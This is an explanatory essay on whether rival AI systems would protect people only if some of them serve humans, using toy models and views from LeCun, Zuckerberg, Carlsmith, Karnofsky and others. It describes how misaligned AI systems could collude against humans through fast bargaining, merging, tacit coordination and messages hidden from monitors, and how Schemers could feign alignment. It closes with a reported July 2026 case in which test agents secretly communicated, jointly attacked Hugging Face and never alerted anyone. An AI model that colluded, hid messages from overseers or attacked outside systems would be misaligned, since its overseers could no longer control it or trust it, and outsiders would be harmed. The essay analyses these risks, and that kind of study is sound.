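# Does a balance of power among AI systems protect people only if some of them act for humans?

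## The claim that rival AI systems would protect people, and the condition attached to it

A balance of power exists when no actor can dominate because the others can resist or punish it. Historians and political scientists mostly use the term for states. In discussions of artificial intelligence, it means a possible future in which companies, governments and individuals run many very capable AI systems at once, and no single system can overcome the rest.

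Some researchers think that an AI system more capable than people, with aims nobody intended, could kill people or take control of the world from them. The claim that rival AI systems would protect people comes up mainly in response to this fear. Sceptics argue that other AI systems of similar strength would resist such a system, much as strong states resist a would-be conqueror. The usual reply is that these rivals keep people safe only if enough of the powerful ones reliably act for people.

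### The claim as its proponents state it

Early versions of the claim concern people who misuse AI. In a December 2015 exchange reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an interviewer asked OpenAI's founders whether giving everybody powerful AI would also strengthen a "Dr. Evil". Co-founder Sam Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AI systems would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Time reported a similar argument by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, in a 2024 letter supporting open-source AI. He expected governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, to check bad actors who have less, provided that everyone can use similar generations of models. In both versions, the bad aim comes from a person, and the AI systems on each side do what their users ask.

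Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, extended the claim to AI systems that go wrong. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he predicted that many groups would build intelligent systems and that some would succeed in making theirs controllable and safe. If another group's system went rogue, people would use the good systems against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He argued that the good systems would be strong enough because progress will be gradual and breakthroughs spread fast, since engineers change employers and rivals invest in something once they know it is possible. He said other groups reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. He applied the same reasoning to propaganda, arguing that a hostile government's persuasive AI system would have to get past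 each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam.

LeCun granted that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not controllable. He put his hope in a different design, "objective-driven" AI, which would work out each answer by optimising an objective that includes guardrails such as obeying humans. He expected engineers to get some guardrails wrong and correct them, as they did over decades of refining the turbojet.

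The fullest recent version of this claim is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay in which Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) could be benevolent to everyone, and safety has to come from competing interests that check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win in court even when the merits were against them, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to harden every system. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he told a reporter that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk others raise.

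Zuckerberg applies the principle to control over AI as well. He argues that as many people and businesses as possible should have competing agents aligned to their own goals, and that several leading laboratories should train models with different values as a further check. Summaries of his claim tend to omit its condition that people must direct the "significant majority" of all intelligence to remain in control. His reason is that a system that improves itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity and so outweigh everyone else combined. He sees no clear reason to rely on superintelligence that people do not direct.

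*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, presents the version of the claim that relies least on friendly systems. Wu defines "multi-AI competition" as a world of AI systems with different goals, in which each has only part of the power and none can destroy or control another. This arrangement lasts for a significant time, but not forever. Wu first argues that such a world is possible, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that the first superintelligence might turn its lead into permanent control. Wu replies that a breakthrough takes time to become power. For example, chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not rule the world. Wu adds that rivals need only the means to resist, which they can usually get sooner than anyone can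 get the means to dominate.

Wu then compares one ruling AI system with several, in three cases:

- No system cares about people. Slavery, neglect and extinction are possible with one system or with many, but Wu considers complete extermination far less likely with many, because their efforts may cancel out.
- Every system wants to help. Several are still better than one, since a well-meaning system can make a terrible mistake, such as drugging everyone into happiness, and the others could stop it.
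- Some systems serve people and some do not. People can join the first group against the second, whereas under a single ruler they could only wait to see how it treats them.

Wu concludes that competition "will probably be safer" but admits that it may still end badly. Wu assigns no probabilities and builds no model. The conclusion is also comparative. A world of competing AI systems could be safer than a world under one dominant system and still leave people with a poor chance of survival, so the dissertation does not show that people would be safe, even if everything in it is correct.

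In its strongest form, the sceptic's claim is that AI progress is gradual and spreads quickly, so no system gets far ahead, and that many developers build systems with different aims. Any system that tries to seize power would therefore face others able to stop it. The sceptic concludes that people live more safely among these systems than under any single one, however good its makers' intentions.

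### Aligned, controlled and misaligned systems

AI systems could stop one another without benefiting people. The term "protective balance" here means a balance of power among AI systems that also keeps people alive and in charge of their own affairs.

An aligned AI system tries to do what the humans it works for want. A misaligned system pursues aims that those humans did not intend and would reject. A controlled system is one that humans can direct, correct and stop, whatever its aims, so a misaligned system can still be controlled. For example, a laboratory with good reason to distrust a system's aims might still use it to find flaws in software, if staff can check its output and shut it down.

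A human-serving system is thus one that reliably acts for humans because it is aligned, controlled or both. Alignment and control can fail in different ways. An aligned system needs no supervisor, but a developer may wrongly believe that a system is aligned. Wu borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's distinction between "Saints", which genuinely serve humans, and "Schemers", which pretend to. The two may behave identically until pretending no longer serves the Schemer's aims. Control doesn't depend on trusting the system's aims, but it does require humans to keep control during the conflict for which they need the system, when it may be acting faster than any supervisor can follow.

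The word "reliably" excludes some helpful systems. In Wu's mixed case, people fight alongside AI systems that support them but are "not necessarily aligned". If nobody controls such a system either, it may stop helping when its interests change. Deciding whose wishes count is harder. An AI system that faithfully helps a dictator is aligned with him but dangerous to everyone else. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute raised this objection to Zuckerberg's letter, telling Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

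### An example with ten systems

Suppose ten developers each run one AI system, and all ten systems are equally capable. A group of systems' capability share is its fraction of all the AI capability relevant to a conflict, so each system here has a share of 10 per cent. Let *n* be the number of human-serving systems. If two developers have aligned their systems, a third keeps a misaligned system under firm control, and the other seven run misaligned systems they cannot control, then *n* is 3 and the human-serving capability share is 30 per cent.

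As long as the ten systems stay independent and resist any bid for dominance, a balance of power exists at every value of *n*, because a system that tries to dominate faces nine equals. None of those nine acts for people when *n* = 0, whereas all of them do when *n* = 10, and the remaining danger then comes from quarrels among people. Real developers are not equally strong, but assuming equal strength isolates the effect of *n*.

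The example also clarifies an objection to Zuckerberg's essay in the technology newsletter Platformer. *Superintelligence is a dragon* argues that he turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether people can control the systems at all. Going from one developer to ten adds rivals but does not by itself increase *n*.

### The reply in three steps

The reply to the sceptic consists of two premises and a conclusion:

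1. A balance of power protects the interests that its members defend.
2. People who cannot match the strongest AI systems need members of the balance that defend people's interests.
3. So a protective balance needs human-serving systems with enough capability.

Zuckerberg's courtroom example illustrates the first premise rather well. Each party is safe because each has a lawyer. Someone without a lawyer would gain little from the other lawyers being evenly matched, and two of those lawyers might settle their dispute at that person's expense.

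The second premise applies only to AI systems that people cannot match. Engineers, police and courts might be able to handle weaker ones without AI allies. But the sceptics quoted above are mostly discussing stronger systems. Zuckerberg means systems "beyond human capacity", and LeCun expects people to have assistants smarter than themselves. The premise could still be wrong, because rival systems might protect people for their own reasons, as Wu suggests.

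The conclusion requires AI systems that are both friendly and powerful. Byrnes (2023) made this point in *Munk AI debate*, responding to LeCun, who had just argued in a public debate that AI poses no existential threat. Byrnes wrote that good people cannot use powerful good AI systems to stop bad ones "if there are no powerful good AIs", and that there may be none if nobody solves the technical problem of alignment. The condition is somewhat broader than alignment, because a developer who failed to align a powerful system but kept it under control could still use it to defend people.

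### Necessary, sufficient, and likely to exist

People on both sides often fail to distinguish three claims about AI systems that serve humans: that a protective balance of power requires them, that they would be enough to produce one, and that developers will build them. Each claim could be true while the others are false.

The reply establishes at most that some AI systems must act for humans if a balance of power is to protect people. If it is right, people in the ten-system world are unprotected at *n* = 0, but it doesn't establish how large *n* has to be. An optimist can accept the reply, and LeCun and Zuckerberg arguably do, since each already puts AI systems that work for people on one side of the contest. A sceptic has to reject it only if they think rivalry alone would protect people.

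Zuckerberg makes the stronger claim that agents aligned to billions of individuals "should be sufficient" for the checks and balances that keep people safe. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* requires reliable alignment and also requires the defensive AI systems to keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned one. Whether they could do so depends partly on whether technology favours attack (infecting people may be much easier than curing them) and partly on the alignment tax, the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Defensive systems that coordinated well enough to keep such an advantage might end up with uncontested power. People would then depend for their safety on a single dominant bloc, the arrangement that the sceptic wanted to avoid. Platformer raises the more immediate objection that Zuckerberg never explains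 how his framework would deal with a harm that leaves no time for correction, such as an engineered pandemic.

LeCun and his critics disagree most sharply about whether engineers will manage to build AI systems that serve humans. LeCun predicts that some developers will succeed. Byrnes thinks that LeCun's own design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity, and according to AISafety.info, nobody yet knows how to align a defensive AI system reliably. Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use agents for such tasks, developers must have solved alignment with individuals. That follows only if users can tell a Saint from a Schemer. Even if LeCun's forecast is correct, it may fall short of what the sceptic needs, because "some will succeed" is true in the ten-system world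 even when *n* is 1 and the other nine systems are on the opposing side.

Anyone judging the sceptic's claim therefore has to check whether rival systems would protect people if none of them acted for people, and whether they would keep competing rather than combine. They then need to count the systems that reliably act for humans and estimate the required share, which is the smallest share of capability that would let those systems protect people. They should estimate this share first for an even contest and then for one that favours attack or defence, and compare it with who holds capability now. Finally, they need to consider the objection that the claim assumes alignment or control will succeed.

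## Checking whether rivals would protect people when none acts for them

Suppose every developer in the ten-system example fails, so *n* is 0. If rivalry among the ten systems would still keep people safe, the word "only" in the reply to the sceptic would be wrong.

### A balance of power that leaves people out

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the main reason for keeping the word "only" in the question. He thinks many misaligned systems of comparable strength could compete and cooperate with one another while people permanently lose their power to all of them together. This danger is broader than a single system taking over the world, which discussions of AI risk sometimes assume is the central threat. He compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which are at the mercy of humans even though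 no single person or institution rules the world. He calls the human position "tenuous" once nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended and also drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth.

The comparison shows that a balance of power can exclude a weaker party, but not that it must. Carlsmith calls the broader chimpanzee argument suggestive but "far from airtight", partly because people will shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He also expects misaligned systems to obstruct one another. And people would start with property, laws, weapons and skills that AI systems may want, none of which chimpanzees had.

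Colonial history is a closer parallel, because the weaker party could trade, fight and sign treaties. In an online discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, a commenter observed that European powers fought one another constantly yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. The commenter imagined a Native American prophet promising that his people would also benefit from the laws that kept the peace among Europeans.

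Another commenter, in a discussion of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, rejected this reading of history, saying that the colonisers cooperated very little and that local peoples took sides in their wars. This matters for whether rival AI systems would combine, but it gives people with no dependable ally little reason to feel safe, because the same commenter describes the rivals as being in "a race to colonize the world". Such a race may decide which rival takes the land without protecting the people who live there. Neither comment is careful history. Kokotajlo (2020) examines European conquest at greater length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, and warns that such cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

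So the parallels don't rule out people staying safe without an AI system on their side. This could happen in four main ways: rivals might block an attack on people for selfish reasons, people might stay useful, the systems' own laws might cover human property, or people might bargain for themselves.

### Rivals that block an attack for their own reasons

Wu argues that a system that cares nothing for people might still defend them if it believed that exterminating them would benefit a rival more than itself. It would then interfere to keep the rival from getting stronger. Wu also expects systems to deal with one another before they turn to people, who could use the time to recover and build up strength in secret. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

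We can use the ten-system example to check who gains. Suppose each system holds resources worth 100 units, and people hold property, such as land and power stations, that is also worth 100 units to the systems. A system whose attack fails loses 10 units, and each of the other nine loses 2 units by blocking it. To keep the sums simple, we assume that people cannot resist by themselves and that seizing their property does not damage it.

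| What happens | Attacker | Each of the other nine | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One system takes everything unopposed | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| The other nine block the attack | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| All ten share the property | 110 | 110 | 0 |

Wu's reasoning works for the second row. An attacker that takes everything ends up with twice the resources of any rival, and its share of all AI resources rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. Giving up 2 units to prevent that could well be worth it, although each of the nine rivals would prefer the others to supply them.

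But all ten systems do better by sharing. Each gains 10 units at people's expense, and no system's position against the others changes, so the reason for blocking the attack disappears. The systems might not be able to agree on such a division or keep to it, but none of them has an interest in people that would make it refuse.

A system that stops an attack also doesn't have to give the property back. If the nine defeat the attacker and then divide the property among themselves, each has about 109 units instead of 98, and the owner is little better off than if the attack had succeeded.

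Rivalry among AI systems therefore protects people only if a seizure of human property would favour some systems over others, the losers could stop it in time, and nobody could offer them a share they would prefer. Equal strength is not enough. These conditions could hold for years while the systems are wary of one another and human property makes up a large part of what they compete for.

Rivals' reasons to protect people weaken as the AI economy grows. Suppose each of ten systems' resources increase a hundredfold, to 10,000, while people's property is still worth 100. A system that seizes all of that property raises its share of AI resources only from 10 to 10.09 per cent, so its rivals have almost no reason to care. The reward for attacking also shrinks relative to what the system already has. However, people can die without anyone attacking them, for example if one system covers farmland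 with solar panels and the others see no threat to themselves. An early sign of trouble would be systems resisting encroachments on one another but ignoring similar encroachments on people, or starting to negotiate over who gets what people own.

### People who remain useful

The table leaves out anything that people do for the systems. Suppose that one of the ten relies on human technicians and would lose 30 units without them. An equal share of the property is only 10 units, so it would rather stop the attack. The other nine could win it over by giving it 40 units and dividing the remaining 60 among themselves, which would leave every system better off. People are safe from such a deal only if the systems' combined losses from destroying them exceed the 100 units of property, which means that many systems must need people or a few must need them very badly.

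AI systems that are better than people at every task might still need people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain why in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, using the example of a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 of billable time, so she hires Betty. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing the return because she gives up less than Alice would by doing it.

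Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Even if it could maintain its own computers better than people can, every hour of computing it used to control repair robots would be an hour it could not use to find primes. It might instead offer people something in exchange for the repairs, perhaps the formula for a vaccine. The advantage of trading need not disappear as the system becomes more capable, because each hour it spends finding primes becomes more valuable too.

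Trade protects people only if the AI systems run short of something people don't need to live. People can live without computer chips, so a system short of chips might hire many people. But they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy, and more efficient than people at the work, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". Although comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, people may not earn enough from it to live on.

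AI systems would not necessarily find human labour wasteful at first, because people might use less energy than computers for a while. Wu estimates that the hardware behind the 2016 version of AlphaGo drew over 164,000 watts, against about 20 watts for a human Go player. The comparison leaves out the energy needed for people's food, housing and transport, and engineers keep reducing the energy that a given computation takes.

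People could also be useful to AI systems without being free. In Wu's worst case, AI systems keep people as slaves only until they no longer need them. And the powerful don't always protect those who make them richer. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants whom it suspected of practising Judaism in secret, even though this damaged Portugal's trade. Salib and Goldstein use this case to argue that trade needs legal protection against violence. It is equally a reason not to expect usefulness alone to keep people safe.

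How long people stay useful depends more on what AI systems are short of than on how intelligent they are. If they are short of chips, trade with people might continue for a very long time. If they are short of energy or land, it could end soon after robots can run mines, power stations and data centres. The signs of this would be fairly visible. Such facilities would operate without human staff, and AI systems would outbid people for electricity and farmland and offer wages too low to live on.

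### Laws that happen to cover human property

Hanson's proposal is meant to work even after people have nothing left to sell. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he suggests thinking about future robots the way we might think about a foreign country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to offer needs the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to respect a retiree's property, but doesn't need them to share the retiree's values. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live long and prosperously in "whatever weird world they conjure". In a very rich economy, even a modest income from property would buy a comfortable life.

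Ten systems with different aims would have good reason to want a general law against theft, because each owns things the other nine could use, and upholding the law may take less effort than constant defence. The law would also protect people if the systems could not easily exempt human property from it. For example, if people and the systems shared courts, registers and lenders, seizing a person's property would cast doubt on every other owner's title. The systems would then protect people as a by-product of keeping the law for their own sakes, without anyone acting on people's behalf.

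The difficulty is keeping people covered by the rule. Hanson discusses a related problem for uploads, or computer copies of human minds, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He grants that everyone outside a small group can always agree, in principle, to break the existing law and exterminate or enslave that group. People today could do this to retirees. He recommends integrating uploads into society as fully as possible, letting them trade and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else.

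Integration probably makes a group harder to rob, but the line between people and AI systems would be unusually easy to see. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a conspicuous stopping place, such as a coastline, that lets rivals limit a conflict without negotiating. Goldstein fears that people and AI systems would have too few focal points in common to limit a war between them. But AI systems might find one with one another, at people's expense. "Take from humans but not from one another" is a simple rule, and a system that followed it would give the others little reason to fear that they were next. A rule that allowed seizure from the weakest owners, whoever they were, would worry every system that might one day be weak.

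The temptation to take people's property also grows with capability. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the idea that, at first glance, creatures with the power to take people's property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what its owners might produce with it. More capable systems get more out of the same land and equipment, and they can probably seize it with less effort. The law protects people's property only if breaking it harms the thief in some further way, such as by losing the trust of other owners.

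Legal protection also depends on who writes the law. Hanson notes that a country admitting many immigrants might worry that they would vote to overturn the law under which its natives prosper. AI systems that controlled the courts and legislatures could legally tax human property until little was left.

Of the four kinds of protection, this one has the best chance of outlasting people's usefulness, but its end is the hardest to predict. It could last as long as the systems are too many, or too distrustful, to risk making an exception. People should worry if AI systems begin to settle their disputes in courts that humans cannot use, or if taxes and ownership rules start to depend on whether the owner is human. If one system seized people's property and the others remained just as willing to lend to it, they would evidently not regard human property as part of the order that protects their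 own.

### Bargaining without an AI agent

People could make a deal with the systems rather than wait to be left alone. Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war, which scholars of international relations use to explain why most conflicts don't end in fighting. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both can do better by dividing it peacefully.

Let *p* be people's chance of winning a war and *d* the fraction of all resources that the war would destroy, with the winner taking the rest. People's expected share from fighting is *p*(1 − *d*), and the AI systems' is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful settlement leaves an extra *d* to divide. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, each side's expected share from fighting is 40 per cent, and any settlement that gives each side more than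 that is better for both.

In this model, even a weak party can have some bargaining power. Suppose people have only a 2 per cent chance of winning, but a war would destroy 20 per cent of resources. People expect 1.6 per cent from fighting and the systems expect 78.4 per cent, so both sides would prefer any settlement that gave people between 1.6 and 21.6 per cent. If the systems could win while destroying only 1 per cent, the range would shrink to between about 2 and 3 per cent. People's position therefore depends heavily on how much loss they can cause if attacked. As their chance of winning and the destruction involved in beating them both approach zero, the systems lose any reason to offer them anything. Goldstein therefore limits the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power, and says it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

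Even within that range, bargaining may fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI systems, because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there has never been such a war to learn from, and weapons designed for human bodies may do nothing to a computer. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they may assume AI systems will always be docile.

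A bargain can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Imagine that people and AI systems divide 100 units a year for ten years, and that a war in any year would destroy 20 per cent of that year's units and of every later year's. People have an even chance of winning in the first year but only a 5 per cent chance afterwards. If people fight at once, they can expect half of 80 units a year, or 400 in all. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 units in the first year. After that, the systems could expect 76 units a year by fighting, so they would leave people at most 24 a year, for a total of at most 316 over the ten years. The systems may promise more, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger. People would therefore do better to fight immediately, and the systems, knowing this, might strike first.

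Some of the concessions that people would most want also shift the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, a system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Granting systems a limited right to improve themselves has the opposite effect, because people then face a more powerful opponent in the next negotiation.

Salib and Goldstein try to get round this problem by replacing one grand bargain with many small ones. They propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. In their model, a side that makes a successful surprise attack gets 5,000 units once, and its victim gets nothing. A side that trades honestly gets 3 units per exchange and can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, trade has yielded more than the attack would have. They support this with evidence about human conflict, including a randomised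 trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

The model is less reassuring than it looks, because it ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but no number of exchanges makes honest trade better than the attack unless the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. If each exchange is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, for example, 3 units per exchange can never add up to more than 300. A small chance each time that trade will end has the same effect, and AI systems that expect to replace human workers soon would have good reason to assume there is one. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model, since neither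 side wants to be the only one that trades.

Their proposal also relies on limits that are hard to reconcile with *n* = 0, where no AI system acts for humans. They would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves or to reproduce, because many cooperating copies of one system might no longer have an incentive to keep the peace. A government that could enforce those limits on a powerful AI system would already have a good deal of control over it. The safest version of the bargain therefore nearly assumes the controlled systems that this case is supposed to exclude.

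Competition among the ten systems might make a bargain somewhat easier to keep. If one of them suddenly improved, the other nine would have their own reasons to restrain it, which could limit the shifts in power that make agreements break down. But if all ten improved at the same rate, the balance among them would hold and none would have cause for alarm, even as people fell steadily further behind.

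Salib and Goldstein argue that people can bargain with AI systems across a wide range of capabilities. A system could ignore the expense and damage of war only if it had cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything else and worked before anyone could respond. Those conditions are hard to meet, but with rapid progress, AI systems could move through the range quickly. The bargain would be failing if systems reopened old agreements after each gain in capability or refused inspections they had earlier accepted.

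### Whether "only" is too strong

Taken strictly, "only if" is false, because a balance of power could protect people without any aligned or controlled AI. Ten misaligned systems might well leave people alone, and even make them rich, if the systems were short of chips, depended heavily on human technicians and could not win a war against people without wrecking much of what they wanted.

If the protection has to last, it is much harder to do without AI systems that act for humans. The four safeguards might not make up for one another's weaknesses, because the same advances could undermine several of them at once. Capable robots, for example, would replace human technicians, make a war easier to win and increase what AI systems could produce on human land. People without AI systems of their own might also fail to notice the danger in time, and would have little power to restore a safeguard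 once it was gone.

A common law might hold indefinitely, or AI systems might always be short of something other than energy or land, and nobody has shown that such arrangements must fail. But these arrangements would depend on the incentives of systems that do not care whether people survive, so relying on them would be unwise. The defensible version of the reply is that people can count on lasting protection from a balance of power only if enough of the powerful systems reliably act for them. Rivalry alone may still give people some years to build such systems, provided the rivals do not join forces first.

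## Checking whether the rivals would combine instead of competing

In the earlier example, all ten systems gained by dividing people's property among themselves, and only a failure to agree could have stopped them. If they agreed, people would face one opponent instead of ten. A coalition, meaning a group of actors that choose their actions together, counts as a single actor in a balance of power, however many companies built its members.

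Suppose the ten systems are equally capable, and three serve humans while seven are misaligned. If the seven compete with each other, the three human-serving systems together hold 30 per cent of all capability, and each misaligned system holds 10 per cent. If the seven form a coalition, the three face an opponent with 70 per cent, although no system has become more capable. So a sceptic who points to the number of AI developers has shown little unless they also show that the developers' systems would not combine.

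### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, answers the balance-of-power objection in a post arguing that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined. He finds the objection reasonable against many horror stories about new military technology. But he thinks a balance among AI systems no longer helps if they collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against people. In that case, he thinks people should compare the total number and resources of AI systems with those of humanity.

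His estimate of those totals doesn't depend on any system being cleverer than a skilled person. He calculates that if a developer builds the first human-level AI system around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. Each of the ten systems in the example might therefore be a larger workforce than most countries have.

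Karnofsky also gives a reason not to be reassured by a long peace. People planning a revolution mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and wait until they can act together. He expects misaligned AI systems to behave well for the same reason, while companies give them more work and perhaps control of robots and weapons.

The reply applies only if AI systems coordinate against people. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that they do, "for some weird reason", and leaves the reasons to later posts. In the comments, a reader asked whether AI systems would really share goals or find one another easier to work with than people. The answer was that nobody can say for certain, but both seem reasonably likely if developers build the systems in very similar ways. Another reader noted that almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people would also have an unusually strong reason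 to unite, although they have often failed to do so against other global problems.

A sceptic can therefore accept everything Karnofsky says about numbers and still deny that the systems would combine, but would have to argue that misaligned systems would be unwilling or unable to cooperate.

### How systems with different aims could cooperate

Some people hope to play misaligned systems off against one another. Each system's aims differ from the other systems' aims as well as from people's, so if people set one system to supervise another, the supervisor has no obvious reason to protect it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, explains why this might fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

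The essay mainly argues that powerful parties can bargain with one another faster than weak parties can bargain with them. It imagines a pre-industrial tribe whose land is wanted by two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other and asks for little in return. But the two nations meet many times between their meetings with the tribe. The nation that received the offer uses it as a threat, and its rival learns roughly what the tribe is planning. The rival then makes a better offer, perhaps including a trade treaty that the tribe has never heard of. The nations settle at the tribe's expense without having to like each other any better.

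AI systems that could exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee considered one would have the same advantage. Even if they agreed on nothing else, they could share an interest in ending human control, because people might switch off or retrain any of them, which would interfere with almost any aim.

Merging would be more ambitious than reaching a settlement. If the systems learned to state their aims exactly, they could build a successor whose aims were a weighted mixture of theirs and give it all their resources. Like a settlement in Goldstein's bargaining model, a merger would spare them the losses of a war. It would also be harder to break than a settlement, because the original systems would have nothing left to fight with.

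People could not safely join such a merger, because they would have to state human values exactly and check that the successor's code contained them. If they could do that, they could build an aligned system instead. According to the essay, each AI system might try to sabotage the successor's construction for its own benefit, but the systems would probably still manage to build it, since human states sometimes succeed in writing treaties.

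One proposal is that AI systems could combine without exchanging messages. Suppose police question two suspects separately, and each knows the other well enough to guess which alibi the other will choose. Their stories match without any planning, while a third suspect, whom they hardly know, contradicts them. The essay argues that very capable AI systems will reason in increasingly similar ways, because there is a best action for any given situation and goal. Each system could then predict that the others would join a plot if it did. People reason differently, so, like the third suspect, they would be unable to coordinate with the AI systems this way.

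One commenter objected that engineers don't run software this way. A typical service answers a short request and then forgets the exchange. An AI system used like this might check a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, with no information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching. The commenter thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and others who predicted collusion had overlooked such details. Having systems forget each exchange is a good safeguard where developers use it, but it rules out work that requires a system to remember what it did yesterday.

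The three proposals require different abilities. The systems would have to solve the alignment problem for themselves to merge, and predict one another extremely well to agree without communicating. Nobody knows whether any AI system will be able to do either. Fast bargaining only requires the systems to communicate with one another more easily than with people, so a sceptic should worry about that proposal first.

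### Why rivals might fail to combine

An AI system normally cannot read the code of another company's system, but that system's owner can. The owner can also use interpretability tools (methods for working out what a model is computing) and has a commercial reason to check that its system isn't secretly working for someone else. Other AI systems would probably do much of this checking. If reading a system's inner workings is the way to learn whether it can be trusted, its owner is better placed to do that than a rival system.

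The same applies to other ways of building trust. If two AI systems plot by email, the people who run the mail server may read the messages, and an investigator can pose as a third AI system and ask about the plan. A misaligned system that is invited to join a plot cannot be sure the invitation isn't a trap. A technique that helps AI systems verify one another's intentions is likely to help people verify them too, so it would be odd to assume that AI systems can easily trust one another while people have no way to tell which systems to trust.

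This argument weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people inspecting them, because the systems may recognise signals that people can neither read nor forge. The essay on misaligned AGIs suggests that they could hide messages in slightly unusual phrasing or programming habits. People might use another AI system to find these messages, but the first message it found could persuade it to change sides.

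People could also reward an informer. In the earlier example, ten systems plan to take property worth 100 units and gain 10 units each. If people promise 15 units to the first system that reveals the plan, and revealing it is enough to stop it, each system would do better by informing. The coalition could give one doubtful member a larger share to keep it loyal, but any of the ten could inform, and giving each of them 15 units would take 150, more than the property is worth. In general, if a plot would bring its *m* members a total gain of *G*, at least one member must receive *G*/*m* or less, so any reward larger than *G*/*m* gives that member a reason to inform.

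A larger plot is therefore easier to break. If 100 members shared the same 100 units, a reward of just over 1 unit would be enough. But the systems might value freedom from human control much more than people's property. If it were worth 2,000 units in total to the ten members, the reward would have to exceed 200 units, which is more than people have. An informer would also need to trust people to pay the reward and protect it from the other members. So rewards should work best early, while people still have plenty to offer and courts that can hold them to their promises.

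If the systems do combine, some may combine on people's side. Another commenter on the essay expected partly aligned systems to form a coalition around humanity's interests, because those interests would be the obvious thing they had in common. The misaligned systems might respond by forming their own coalition. The commenter compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis powers in the Second World War, and thought the Axis powers would have turned on one another if they had won. The essayist conceded that the essay had not answered the strongest case for optimism.

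This is a good objection to the idea that every AI system would join against people. But it assumes that some systems are partly aligned, so it doesn't help a sceptic who thinks rivalry alone will keep people safe. The misaligned coalition would eventually fall apart, but that doesn't help much either, because the coalition would only have to last until people had lost.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

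The best real-world evidence about AI systems combining comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents cybersecurity tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was a separate run of a model working on its own task, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other. Some found a way to leave messages on an improvised message board. Hundreds then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

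Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers the period up to 13 July and gives these counts:

| Group | Number of agents |
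|---|---|
| Ran in the tests | Tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | About 700 |
| Had used the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533, of whom over 90 per cent joined |
| Considered alerting people | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted people | None |

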